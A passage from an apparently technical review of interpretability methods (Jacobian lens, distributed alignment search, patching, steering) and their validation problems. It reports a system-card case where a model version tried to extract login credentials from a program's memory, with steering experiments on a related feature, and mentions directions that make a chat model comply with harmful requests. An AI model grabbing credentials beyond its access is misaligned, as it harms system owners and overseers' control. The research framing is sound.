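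These results show that the method can find behaviours nobody labelled in advance, but not that the network uses the directions it finds when running normally. The method is meant to find even directions that are never active in the available data, so some of its effects may depend on activations that no ordinary input produces. It also found more than 200 linearly independent directions that made a chat model comply with harmful requests, far more than one would expect if each had its own role in ordinary refusals.

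### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that finds a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer ℓ, they compute the average Jacobian

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over 1,000 prompts, all token positions t, and every position t′ at or after t. This matrix estimates how a small change in layer ℓ affects the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones. Multiplying it by the matrix W_U, which turns final activations into word scores, gives one row per token. The row for "soccer" is roughly the direction that most increases the score of "soccer", now or later, averaged over contexts.

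The J-lens thus gives an average of the gradient g from the discussion of steering. Park and colleagues could read the gradient directly from the word vectors, but only in the final layer. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix. The tuned lens learns a translation for each layer that predicts the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens tends to show the final answer while the model is still computing an intermediate step.

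They used the J-lens both to read activations and to change them. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" ranked high in the lens's output just before the model named it. Swapping the activation's coordinates along the "soccer" and "rugby" directions made the model answer "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

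A second experiment bears directly on the two-step method. The researchers recorded activations on "Tell me about" followed by a concept, then subtracted the average over 100 other concepts to get a kind of difference in means. They split each resulting vector into a part built from 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, succeeded in 5%. The remainder's small effect disappeared when they held the J-lens coordinates at their original values in later layers.

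Most of what distinguishes a concept in the activations therefore had little influence on which word the model reported. This measure favours the J-lens because its directions are derived from effects on words. The part that had little influence here could still affect other behaviour, such as grammar or the facts in a longer answer.

Stronger evidence comes from words that the model neither reads nor writes. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model has to identify France before it can answer Paris. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, points out that in Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate country changed the answer more effectively than swapping the answer itself. This would be surprising if the lens only found directions that promote the final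 word. Nanda and two colleagues replicated the main findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, although for some prompts the two kinds of swap worked about equally well.

An independent researcher tried to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 and could not. The test compared how highly each lens ranked the token that the model predicted. The J-lens did worse in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and its one reported win was by a single rank. It was also worse at predicting the next five tokens, which should have suited it better. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving the first 32 tokens of each sequence out of the calculation improved the typical rank it gave the predicted token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, still far behind the logit lens.

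The small sample is unlikely to explain this, since ten prompts were almost as good as 1,000 in Anthropic's tests. A better explanation may be that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, as the researcher acknowledges. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that it fails entirely on some other models, such as BLOOM and OPT. The comparison also scores the lenses on predicting the model's text, whereas the most interesting results in Claude concern intermediate concepts that Claude doesn't write down. The failure is still a reason to check the lens on each new model, particularly a small one.

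The lens is less different from detection than its definition suggests. If the activations h follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, then for any smooth output score f that depends only on h,

average of ∇f(h) = Σ⁻¹ Cov(h, f(h))

The left side is an average causal effect. The right side is the set of weights that a linear regression would learn from recorded activations and output scores, without any intervention. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a relation like this to connect the J-lens to the best linear prediction of the output, and works out how the two differ when the activations aren't Gaussian or the network isn't linear. They can also differ if the output depends on other token positions that vary together with h. An ordinary probe is a different tool because it predicts a researcher's label for the input instead of the network's output.

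Barez and colleagues list two limits of the lens. It works with single tokens, so it has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to express, and its readings are clear only in a certain range of layers. In Claude, the readings from the first third of the network were mostly noise. A variant called the R-Lens is meant to give cleaner readings in early layers, but *U-Space* (2026), a study of how models represent uncertainty, found no improvement there.

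Averaging intervention results across contexts can hide effects that are positive in some contexts and negative in others. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* therefore sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster.

### What a joint search costs

DAS requires a hypothesis and enough base and source inputs to test it. Writing the hypothesis is easy for a logical AND, but much harder for a concept like honesty, where nobody knows the intermediate steps. Causal Direction Extraction needs closely matched pairs, which are also hard to write for abstract concepts. Deep causal transcoding and the J-lens need neither a hypothesis nor matched pairs, but researchers have to do more of the interpretation afterwards. A probe needs only labelled examples, which don't have to come in pairs.

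A joint search also takes more computation, because every training step runs the later layers forwards and backwards. Alpaca's activations have 4,096 entries, so a full rotation matrix has about 16.8 million parameters, and Wu and colleagues repeated the search for many token positions in seven layers. Searching for a single direction takes much less computation. Causal Direction Extraction took about 15 minutes per direction on one processor. Fitting a J-lens once covers the whole vocabulary. Nanda and colleagues fitted one to a model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight processors, using four prompts.

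A search optimises only the effects that the researcher measures, and this limit is the hardest to remove. The score in *CausalGym* compares two words and ignores all others. Suppose a swap reduces the probability of "is" from 0.9 to 0.0001 and the probability of "are" from 0.1 to 0.01. The model now gives almost 99% of its probability to other words, so it has stopped doing the task, yet the score is log 900, or about 6.8. The search can also select a dormant pathway like the one that Makelov and colleagues constructed, because the output looks the same as it would if the search had found a pathway the model normally uses.

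Researchers can make the objective penalise some side effects. In the task about cities, Mueller and colleagues asked about a different attribute in half of the test prompts. A direction for the continent has to change the answer to "Paris is on the continent of" without changing the answer about the language spoken in Paris. This penalises directions that carry too much information about the city, but only for the attributes that the researchers included.

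## Whether a search for causal effect can confirm its own result

Researchers who run a joint search often cite the effect it optimised as evidence that the network uses the direction it found. The main argument for keeping detection and causal testing apart is that this uses the same effect twice, first to choose the direction and then to confirm it. A direction chosen by detection alone could have failed the causal test, so passing it is new evidence.

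### The argument from independence

A successful intervention supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it would have been unlikely if the hypothesis were false. Bayes' theorem makes this precise. Let "used" mean that the network relies on the direction in normal runs. Then

odds after the test = odds before × P(success | used) / P(success | not used)

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that the network uses a given direction. If a detected direction would pass the test 80% of the time when the network uses it and 5% of the time when it doesn't, a pass raises the odds to 16 to 1. If the rates for an optimised direction are 95% and 70%, a pass raises the odds to only about 1.4 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the argument depends on how often a search finds a direction that passes even though the network doesn't use it.

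There is good evidence that a search for causal effect can confirm its own result. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in an MLP whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and Arora and colleagues found that DAS produced causal effects even in untrained models. But searches can also fail. Two of the four causal models that Wu and colleagues tested on Alpaca never came close to the accuracy of the others. A successful search is therefore some evidence for its result, and the evidence is stronger if the search had to fit many examples with few adjustable parameters.

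The argument also assumes that a detected direction could have failed the causal test, and the null result on risk-taking shows that some do. However, finding a direction independently of the test rules out only the possibility that it succeeded because the researcher selected for success. The direction can still work for the wrong reason. In the network that Grant and colleagues constructed, the difference in means produced the right answer through a unit that no natural input activates.

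Finally, the argument assumes that a joint search provides no evidence beyond the effect it optimised. But a researcher can reverse the usual order and check whether the optimised direction also detects the concept in ordinary text, which the search did not optimise for. This check is useful but not conclusive, since the mixed direction in Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron network tracks the input perfectly. Researchers more commonly reply to the argument by testing the direction on new inputs.

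### What held-out inputs test

On held-out inputs, an optimised direction can fail after all, because it may fit only the examples used to find it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain what this test leaves open. They write the effect of a direction d on inputs about an entity ε, such as a particular person or city, as

e_ε(d) = s(d) + r_ε(d)

where s(d) is the average effect across all entities and r_ε(d) is the part specific to one of them. On new entities from the same distribution, the specific part averages out to zero and the shared part remains. The shared part includes everything the intervention does to all inputs alike, whether or not the network does it in normal runs.

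For example, suppose swapping along a direction raises a score by 3 on the training names, and 0.4 of this depends on those particular names. The expected effect on new names is 2.6. If the activation at that place normally raises the score by only 1, testing on new names removes 0.4 of the excess of 2 and leaves 1.6. A dormant pathway that opens for every input would also survive this test. Held-out inputs show whether an effect generalises, but not whether the network produces it by itself. To find that out, the researcher needs a comparison that the search could not influence.

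### When part of an activation has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state patching for this comparison because it requires no learning or selection. Patching a single learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole state, even though the direction is only part of the activation.

To see how this can happen, let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations and g the gradient of the output score. To first order, which means ignoring any curvature in the later layers, replacing the whole activation changes the score by g·Δ. Swapping only the component along a unit vector d changes it by

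(g·d)(d·Δ)

The effects along a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to the total effect, g·Δ. The effect along one direction can therefore exceed the total only if the effects along the others add up to a negative number.

Take g = (2, −1) and Δ = (1, 1):

| What the patch replaces | Movement of the activation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (1, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 2 |
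| Second coordinate | (0, 1) | −1 |
| Best single direction, (0.99, 0.16) | (1.13, 0.18) | 2.08 |
| Direction perpendicular to the best one | (−0.13, 0.82) | −1.08 |

The largest effect that any single direction can have is

½(g·Δ + ‖g‖‖Δ‖) = ½(1 + √5 × √2) ≈ 2.08

and the direction that achieves it lies halfway between g and Δ. It does more than leave out the coordinate that lowers the score. It moves the first coordinate by 1.13, although the two runs differ there by only 1, so it exaggerates the change that the network itself makes. Swapping along Δ, in contrast, gives exactly 1, and so does swapping along g.

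An excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. If the second coordinate carried a separate property that changed along with the concept, 2 would be the concept's own effect and whole-state patching would understate it. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation on six grammatical tasks from *CausalGym* in which the subject's noun changes along with its number (from "minister" to "senators", for instance). They built new pairs in which only the number changes, and DAS still exceeded whole-state patching in all 84 combinations of model and task. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

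They attribute most of the excess to the training objective and distinguish three kinds of objective. An effect-seeking objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. The cross-entropy loss that DAS normally uses behaves much like this, because it reaches zero only when the network gives the predicted word with complete certainty. A target-aimed objective is lowest at a chosen effect, such as the effect of whole-state patching. A representation-only objective ignores the effect, as probes and differences in means do. According to the theory, an effect-seeking objective should reach the top of the possible range, 2.08 in the example, and a target-aimed one should reach its target if any direction can.

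The experiments covered 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Tanyel and Ayvaz began with the output of the last layer at the final token. The prediction depends only on this activation, so patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect ranged across models from 1.64 to 3.00 times that of the whole activation. They then repeated the search from the same starting directions, but with a squared error aimed at the whole-state effect. The median distance from that effect fell to 3.0%. Since only the objective had changed, this is strong evidence that the network and the data were not enough to produce the excess.

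DAS still had a larger effect than whole-state patching on new inputs of the same kind, as expected from the argument about held-out inputs. With new sentence templates in the name-completion task, this happened in all 13 cases with two names. On a harder test with different grammatical constructions, the median effect of DAS fell to 0.45 times that of the whole activation. But in more than half of those 210 cases, the researchers could not reliably find any direction with a larger effect than the whole activation. In the 97 cases where they could, DAS had a larger effect 90 times.

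They examined 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region inside the six smallest models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching in 16,489 of them. In 4,300, DAS changed the output but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when they also patched a second region of the same layer. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input. Much of DAS's excess effect over whole-state patching came from changes in how much later layers attended to the patched token. Holding the attention weights at their original values removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

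Aiming the search at the whole-state effect at each location corrected the size of the learned effects, bringing them close to that target. This agreement doesn't independently confirm the result either, because the researchers chose the target.

In *CausalGym*, the published DAS score for the typical task was two to three times the score for whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code had swapped the token positions of the two inputs, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. With the error corrected, the scores for the difference in means and the probes rose nearly to the level of whole-state patching on those tasks, so the error probably explains part of the published gap between them and DAS. DAS still scored higher than every other method and whole-state patching, but its lead over whole-state patching is an excess of the kind just described, so it is not evidence that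 DAS located the concept better.

### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting whole-state patching beside every learned effect. The researcher patches the whole state at the same location, both alone and together with one other region of the layer, and uses the larger effect. If the learned effect is reliably larger than this, the researcher attributes the excess to the objective and does not count it as stronger evidence. If whole-state patching has no positive effect, the learned effect is not evidence that the network uses that location. The researcher also repeats the learned intervention with attention held fixed. The procedure takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs.

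They illustrate the check with a 500-million-parameter model that reads "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and then has to continue with a word such as "great" or "terrible". The table gives average effects over many such reviews, as multiples of the effect of replacing the whole input:

| Location | Whole activation | DAS | DAS with attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
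| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Final token, after the last layer | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

A researcher using only DAS would conclude that "cherished" at layer 10 matters more than "sweet" at layer 8. Whole-state patching suggests instead that "sweet" matters five times as much as "cherished".

The check tests only the size of a direction's effect, and a wrong direction can have an effect of the right size. In Makelov and colleagues' three-neuron network, the mixed direction has the same effect as the whole activation, so it passes. The residual stream direction that they considered faithful in GPT-2 has a larger effect than the whole activation, so it fails. The theory covers swaps along perpendicular directions, and the measurements don't apply to steering or ablation.

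The difference in means does well in this comparison. If all pairs change the activation along one line and the class determines the answer, swapping along the difference in means has, to first order, the same effect as whole-state patching, so its measured effect is not inflated. But the two match because the swap reproduces nearly everything that changed between the two runs, so its success shows little about which part of the change the network uses.

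### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

DAS looks for a variable by rotating the activations, which is a fairly restrictive operation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider a search that may use any reversible function, which they call an alignment map, to translate activations into new coordinates and back. They prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task achieves perfect IIA on any network that performs the task.

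The theorem depends on five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. At every layer, each possible output must be reachable from some activation. The network must have enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer. And the network must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, and they prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct.

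The proof turns the alignment map into a lookup table. There are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each activation a code in which every coordinate identifies the entire activation. Swapping one coordinate between two runs then creates a mixed code that identifies both runs. No input produces this code without a swap, so the map can translate it back into an unused activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The map thereby carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the resulting activation into an answer.

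Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. On the name-completion task, they tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They found alignments with an IIA of 100% in randomly initialised language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models could not solve the task even after training, so the map succeeded even though the theorem's last assumption did not hold.

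In a small network that compares pairs of objects, flexible maps also hid differences between layers. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the hypothesised comparisons was close to perfect in every layer with a nonlinear map, but with a rotation it dropped in the third layer, which suggested that the comparisons were harder to find there.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a search will find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the small network stores a copy of the first object, even nonlinear maps stayed at an IIA of about 50%. When they reduced the training set to 1,000 examples, the map fitted over 99% of them, so the earlier failure was probably due to the map's limited capacity.

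Testing on held-out inputs helps more with this problem than with inflated effects. In the main experiment on names, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could be familiar. When the researchers tested on entirely new names, they could no longer align the algorithm with a randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model, while the trained model still reached a perfect IIA. New names therefore distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had not, which new sentences alone had failed to do.

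The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps because a rotation can't be adjusted separately for each pair of runs. Once a direction d is fixed, every swap adds d(d·Δ) to the activation. A wrong hypothesis can therefore fail, because the map can't send a particular mixture to an activation that gives the predicted output. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps approached a perfect IIA only as the model learned the task during training, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout.

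This protection comes from assuming that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace. If it doesn't, a linear search may reject a correct hypothesis, but without the assumption, a successful search may mean nothing. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the relevant features are linear. Linear maps don't prevent inflation, however, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found it even with a single direction. Sutter and colleagues also observed linear maps whose IIA exceeded the network's own accuracy, and suggest that these maps may have partly learned the task.

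### Different explanations that pass the same test

Several incompatible explanations may pass the same test, even one that can fail. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such explanations in networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. They compared two orders of search. In "what-then-where", researchers propose an algorithm and then look for a place in the network that implements it, as in DAS. In "where-then-what", they first find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, and then interpret what its parts compute. Like the two-step method, the second order leaves part of the work for later, but researchers still choose the circuit by its output rather than by detection.

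The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons with a perfect IIA. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the test could not show which algorithm the network used or where. When they instead looked for circuits first and interpreted them second, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

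As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 for the what-then-where strategy and from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had only one interpreted circuit.

Tasks this simple easily allow several explanations. XOR has only four distinct inputs apart from added noise, so very different explanations can agree on all of them. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model has to handle far more varied inputs, which may rule out more explanations, but it also has far more parts where explanations could be found. Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from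 ones.

Neither order of search guarantees a unique answer. Even when the test is independent of the search, a successful result is evidence against a rival explanation only if that explanation implies a different result. In the two-step method, a detected direction therefore gains more support from an experiment that other plausible directions fail than from a large effect alone.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether uniqueness matters. If the aim is to predict or control behaviour, several explanations may serve equally well. They see the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues partly in these terms, since a direction can be useful for control even if it misrepresents how the network normally works. But explanations that place the same variable in different neurons predict different results from editing those neurons, so a researcher who plans such an edit needs to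 know which explanation is right.

### Selection among detected candidates

The two-step method clearly provides a more independent test than a search for causal effect when a researcher picks one direction by detection and tests it once. Many researchers instead choose among several candidate directions by comparing their effects, as Arditi and colleagues did.

Suppose each useless candidate has a 5% chance of passing a causal test by luck. With ten independent candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With the 160 candidates in the earlier example, it is over 99.9%. The real figure would be lower because directions from neighbouring layers resemble one another, but finding a candidate that passes would still be much less surprising than if only one had been tested.

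Selection also exaggerates the measured effect. If each measurement has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the best of 160 independent candidates with no effect will appear to have an effect of about 8 points. Testing the chosen direction on fresh prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did, corrects for both kinds of chance error, but not for an effect that is shared by all prompts and absent from normal runs. A researcher who selects among candidates therefore still has this problem, as does one who runs a joint search.

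Selecting from a list of differences in means leaves little room to inflate the result. Summed over the locations that Tanyel and Ayvaz compared, differences in means had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching, and average gradients had 0.93 times. Directions halfway between the two had 2.11 times the effect of whole-state patching, without any training. A researcher who adds such directions to the list and keeps the one with the largest effect could therefore inflate the result as DAS does.

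Choosing the layer or token position by effect is also selection, though it is easy to overlook. In every layer, *CausalGym* reports each method's result at its best sentence region, including for directions found by detection, and it chooses that region on the same pairs it uses for the score. Tanyel and Ayvaz show how much such choices can matter, using a sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues had found with DAS. At its best layer, the direction had reached 109.8% of the effect of patching the whole state. A new run gave 114.7%, but the interval ran from 85.0% to 137.4% after allowing for the choice of layer, so the excess over 100% could be due to chance.

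### Disclosing what a causal claim assumes

Readers can judge these problems only if researchers say how they chose a direction and what must be true for its effect to support their conclusion. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that papers include this information as standard. They borrow the practice from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally state the assumptions under which their data identify it.

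Under their proposal, researchers state in the abstract whether their paper makes a causal claim. They also name the strategy meant to identify the cause, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. This goes further than Joshi and colleagues' advice to match the strength of a claim to the evidence, because researchers must also explain what makes the evidence relevant.

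Lin and Liu list typical assumptions for each method. For activation patching, they are that the patch doesn't open a dormant pathway and that the output measure captures the behaviour in question. For a probe followed by ablation, they are that the ablation removes all of the concept and that the concept is concentrated in a small part of the activations. For DAS, the assumption is that the optimisation finds a real correspondence and not a statistical artefact. SAE researchers often assume that the dictionary recovers the network's own features. Leask and colleagues tested that assumption in 2025. They compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same model and found that about a third of the larger SAE's features were missing from the smaller one.

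Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers to see how often they state such assumptions. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure of success, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces behaviour, as causal support without explaining why it identifies the cause. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no dedicated sections, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section would rarely be visible. The coders agreed in only 57% of cases on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

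Readers who know a study's assumptions can work out which experiment to ask for, though disclosure can't make a doubtful assumption true. If a DAS study states its objective, readers can ask for a comparison with whole-state patching. A DAS study that uses a nonlinear map should report results on an untrained network and on entities that did not appear in training. A study of a detected direction should report how many candidates, layers and intervention strengths the researchers tried, and which of those choices they made after seeing the effect.

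## Whether one direction at a time can capture a mechanism

Both the two-step method and a joint search usually end with a single direction, which researchers then treat as having the same causal role on every input. This was true by construction in the earlier two-coordinate example, because the later layers computed the same linear score from every activation. In a transformer, the effect of moving along a direction also depends on the rest of the activation and on the surrounding text. If it depends on them strongly, no single direction can describe how the network uses a concept, no matter how researchers found it.

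### Three factors in the effect of a direction

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) work out what determines a direction's effect on a single input. They measure a concept by the total probability the model gives to tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let p be the vector of the model's next-token probabilities, and let r be a vector with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The total is then r·p.

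A small step along a direction v changes the logits in proportion to Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation. Working through the function that turns logits into probabilities gives the change in the concept's probability per unit step:

Cov(r, Jv) = σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

The covariance, the standard deviations σ and the correlation all run over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability.

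The first factor, capacity, measures how much the step changes the relative scores of the plausible next tokens. It is zero if all the logits rise equally, because the probabilities then stay the same. The second, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's current probability. It is largest when P is one half and small when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. The third, alignment, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the tokens that gain are the ones that express the concept.

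Suppose the only possible next tokens are "green", "blue" and "red", with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the concept is green. In one context, a step along v changes their logits at rates of 2, 1 and 0. In another context with the same probabilities, the rates are 1, 2 and 0.

| | First context | Second context |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Responsiveness | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Alignment | 0.79 | −0.11 |
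| Change in the probability of "green" per unit step | 0.22 | −0.04 |

In the second context, the step raises the logit for "green" but lowers its probability, because the logit for "blue" rises more. The formula describes only the next token, so Shafran and Geva sum the same expression over later positions to measure effects on later tokens.

### How much the factors vary between contexts

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used texts written by a language model with and without each concept to compute a difference in means and a linear probe at five depths. They added the difference in means while the models processed 16,000 passages of web text and measured how the concept's probability changed. For each factor, they compared the quarter of cases with the highest values to the quarter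 with the lowest.

Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that adding a concept's direction made the concept less likely. When all three factors were low, the effect was practically zero.

The effect of a small step is the product of the three factors, so it follows from the algebra that a small factor means a small effect. The experiment also shows that real interventions behave roughly as the formula predicts and that the factors vary widely in ordinary text. The 95% figure isn't evidence against using detection to choose directions, because responsiveness is the same for every direction and a better direction would face the same limit.

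Capacity does depend on the direction. Its square is vᵀGv, where

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

The eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues are the directions to which the output is most sensitive. In a typical context, nearly all the sensitivity lay in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, out of about 4,000. The difference in means had 90% more capacity than a random direction, and the probe had 38% more. These advantages are modest compared with the roughly tenfold advantage that any direction in the span of those directions would have if the sensitivity were spread evenly over them.

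To test responsiveness, Shafran and Geva looked at which tokens gained probability when they steered the model. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the gains went to tokens that already ranked in the top 2.5% of the vocabulary. This limit is looser than it sounds, since Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and the top 2.5% still includes about 3,200. Random directions gave a similar result, which suggests the limit comes from the context.

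Of the factors, alignment most directly challenges the idea of a fixed direction. For each concept, Shafran and Geva took eight neutral contexts and computed the direction with the best alignment in each. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts were almost perpendicular. They were more similar in later layers, but in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. A direction taken from another context achieved less than 10% of the best possible alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

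A fixed direction may do better than these figures suggest. A direction fitted to one context is likely to transfer poorly because it relies on whatever happens to work there. If many directions have a cosine of 0.2 with one another, their average has a cosine of about √0.2, or 0.45, with each of them. One direction could therefore work moderately well in many contexts without being the best in any. This is much less plausible in early layers, where the best directions are almost completely dissimilar.

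The factors also vary within a single prompt. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the correct answer is "blue". Shafran and Geva calculated how a small step along the direction for green, taken at each token in turn, would change the probability of answering "green". Capacity is highest at the last token, but alignment there is only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", seven tokens earlier. A step at "green" therefore has 3.2 times the effect of one at the last token. A researcher who steered only at the last token, as Walsh and Barkett did in their study of risk-taking, could see a weak effect from a direction that has a larger effect at another token.

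A feature's effect can vary while its role stays the same. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature may support an operation, such as copying, whose values come from the context. A feature that copies a name would promote "Mary" in one sentence and "Tom" in another while doing the same job. Shafran and Geva tie each concept to a fixed list of tokens, so by their measure this feature would look inconsistent.

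### Probes restricted to sensitive directions

Shafran and Geva use capacity to build what they call causal probes. For each concept and layer, they average G over the example texts and keep the directions to which the output is most sensitive (128 in the main results). They train a linear probe on the usual labels, but project its weights back onto those directions after every training step. The probe therefore can't rely on parts of the activation that help with detection but hardly affect the output.

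They steered with the resulting directions and scored the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept, much as AxBench does. The median steering score was higher than with ordinary probes by 118% in Gemma-2-9B, 57% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 23% in Mistral-7B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

However, the causal probes often steered only about as well as the difference in means, which can be computed without Jacobians. Some of the gain may also come from regularisation, because confining a probe to 128 directions limits its weights much as a ridge penalty does. A comparison with probes confined to the 128 directions of greatest variance would separate the effect of regularisation from the effect of which directions were chosen.

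Causal probes only partly merge the two steps. G depends on how the output responds, but it contains no information about which tokens express the concept. It identifies directions that change the output, and the labels select among them. A causal probe can still promote the wrong words, so a later intervention is still a real test. Causal probes therefore weaken the argument from independence less than distributed alignment search does.

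Causal probes don't solve the problem of context, though. They average sensitivity over many texts to get one fixed direction, and their training doesn't control alignment, which can reverse the effect.

### Features whose effects change

A reversal of this kind occurred in Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models of early 2026. Anthropic's April system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a session in which an earlier version needed login credentials it didn't have and went as far as trying to extract them from a running program's memory. An SAE feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the attempt.

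Anthropic then replayed the session while steering with this feature. Suppressing the feature reduced the search for credentials, because the model went about its task in ordinary ways. Amplifying it also reduced the search, because the model more often flagged the task as unsafe and refused. In some other situations, moderate amplification made the misbehaviour more likely, and refusals took over only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its badness, so a little amplification prompts the action and a lot triggers refusal. A researcher who tried one strength in one situation could have concluded either that the feature promotes risky actions or that it prevents them.

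Anthropic also compared the model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The causal effects of individual features often changed during this stage, which made it hard to explain a change in behaviour by features becoming more or less active. The system card gives no figures for how many features changed or by how much.

The finding matters to anyone who validates a direction once and keeps using it after further training. That training can change how later layers respond to the direction without changing the activations much. The direction then still detects its concept just as well, so researchers have to repeat the intervention as well as the detection test to find out whether its effect has changed.

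However, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the same neurons before and after fine-tuning and found that fine-tuning reuses functions they had acquired in pretraining. Both findings could be true if a neuron keeps its function while later layers change how they respond to it.

### Structure that belongs to the data

Even a direction with a stable effect may not be one of the units in which the network computes. *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, a 2025 forum post from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe how activations are distributed, from features of the model, which the model's own computations use. The post argues that methods that look at one layer's activations in isolation, as SAEs do, will tend to find features of the activations.

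In its simplest example, a network receives two numbers, x and y, which always lie on a complicated curve. The network treats them as unrelated, but anyone who studied its activations would find the curve and might mistake it for something the network had learned. Real data contain far more regularities than any network can use, and many of them will show up in the network's activations.

As another example, suppose a network processes blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE can represent each object with two active features, one for colour and one for shape, or with a single feature such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the single feature, so the SAE learns four combinations that the network doesn't use as units.

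An intervention might not expose this mistake. Amplifying "blue square" would make the model more likely to mention both blue and squares, as the label predicts. Testing a new object, such as a blue triangle, would expose the mistake, because the SAE has no feature for it although the network's colour direction still works. An interchange intervention that tried to transfer colour without shape would also expose it, but a researcher would have to suspect that colour was a separate variable before running it.

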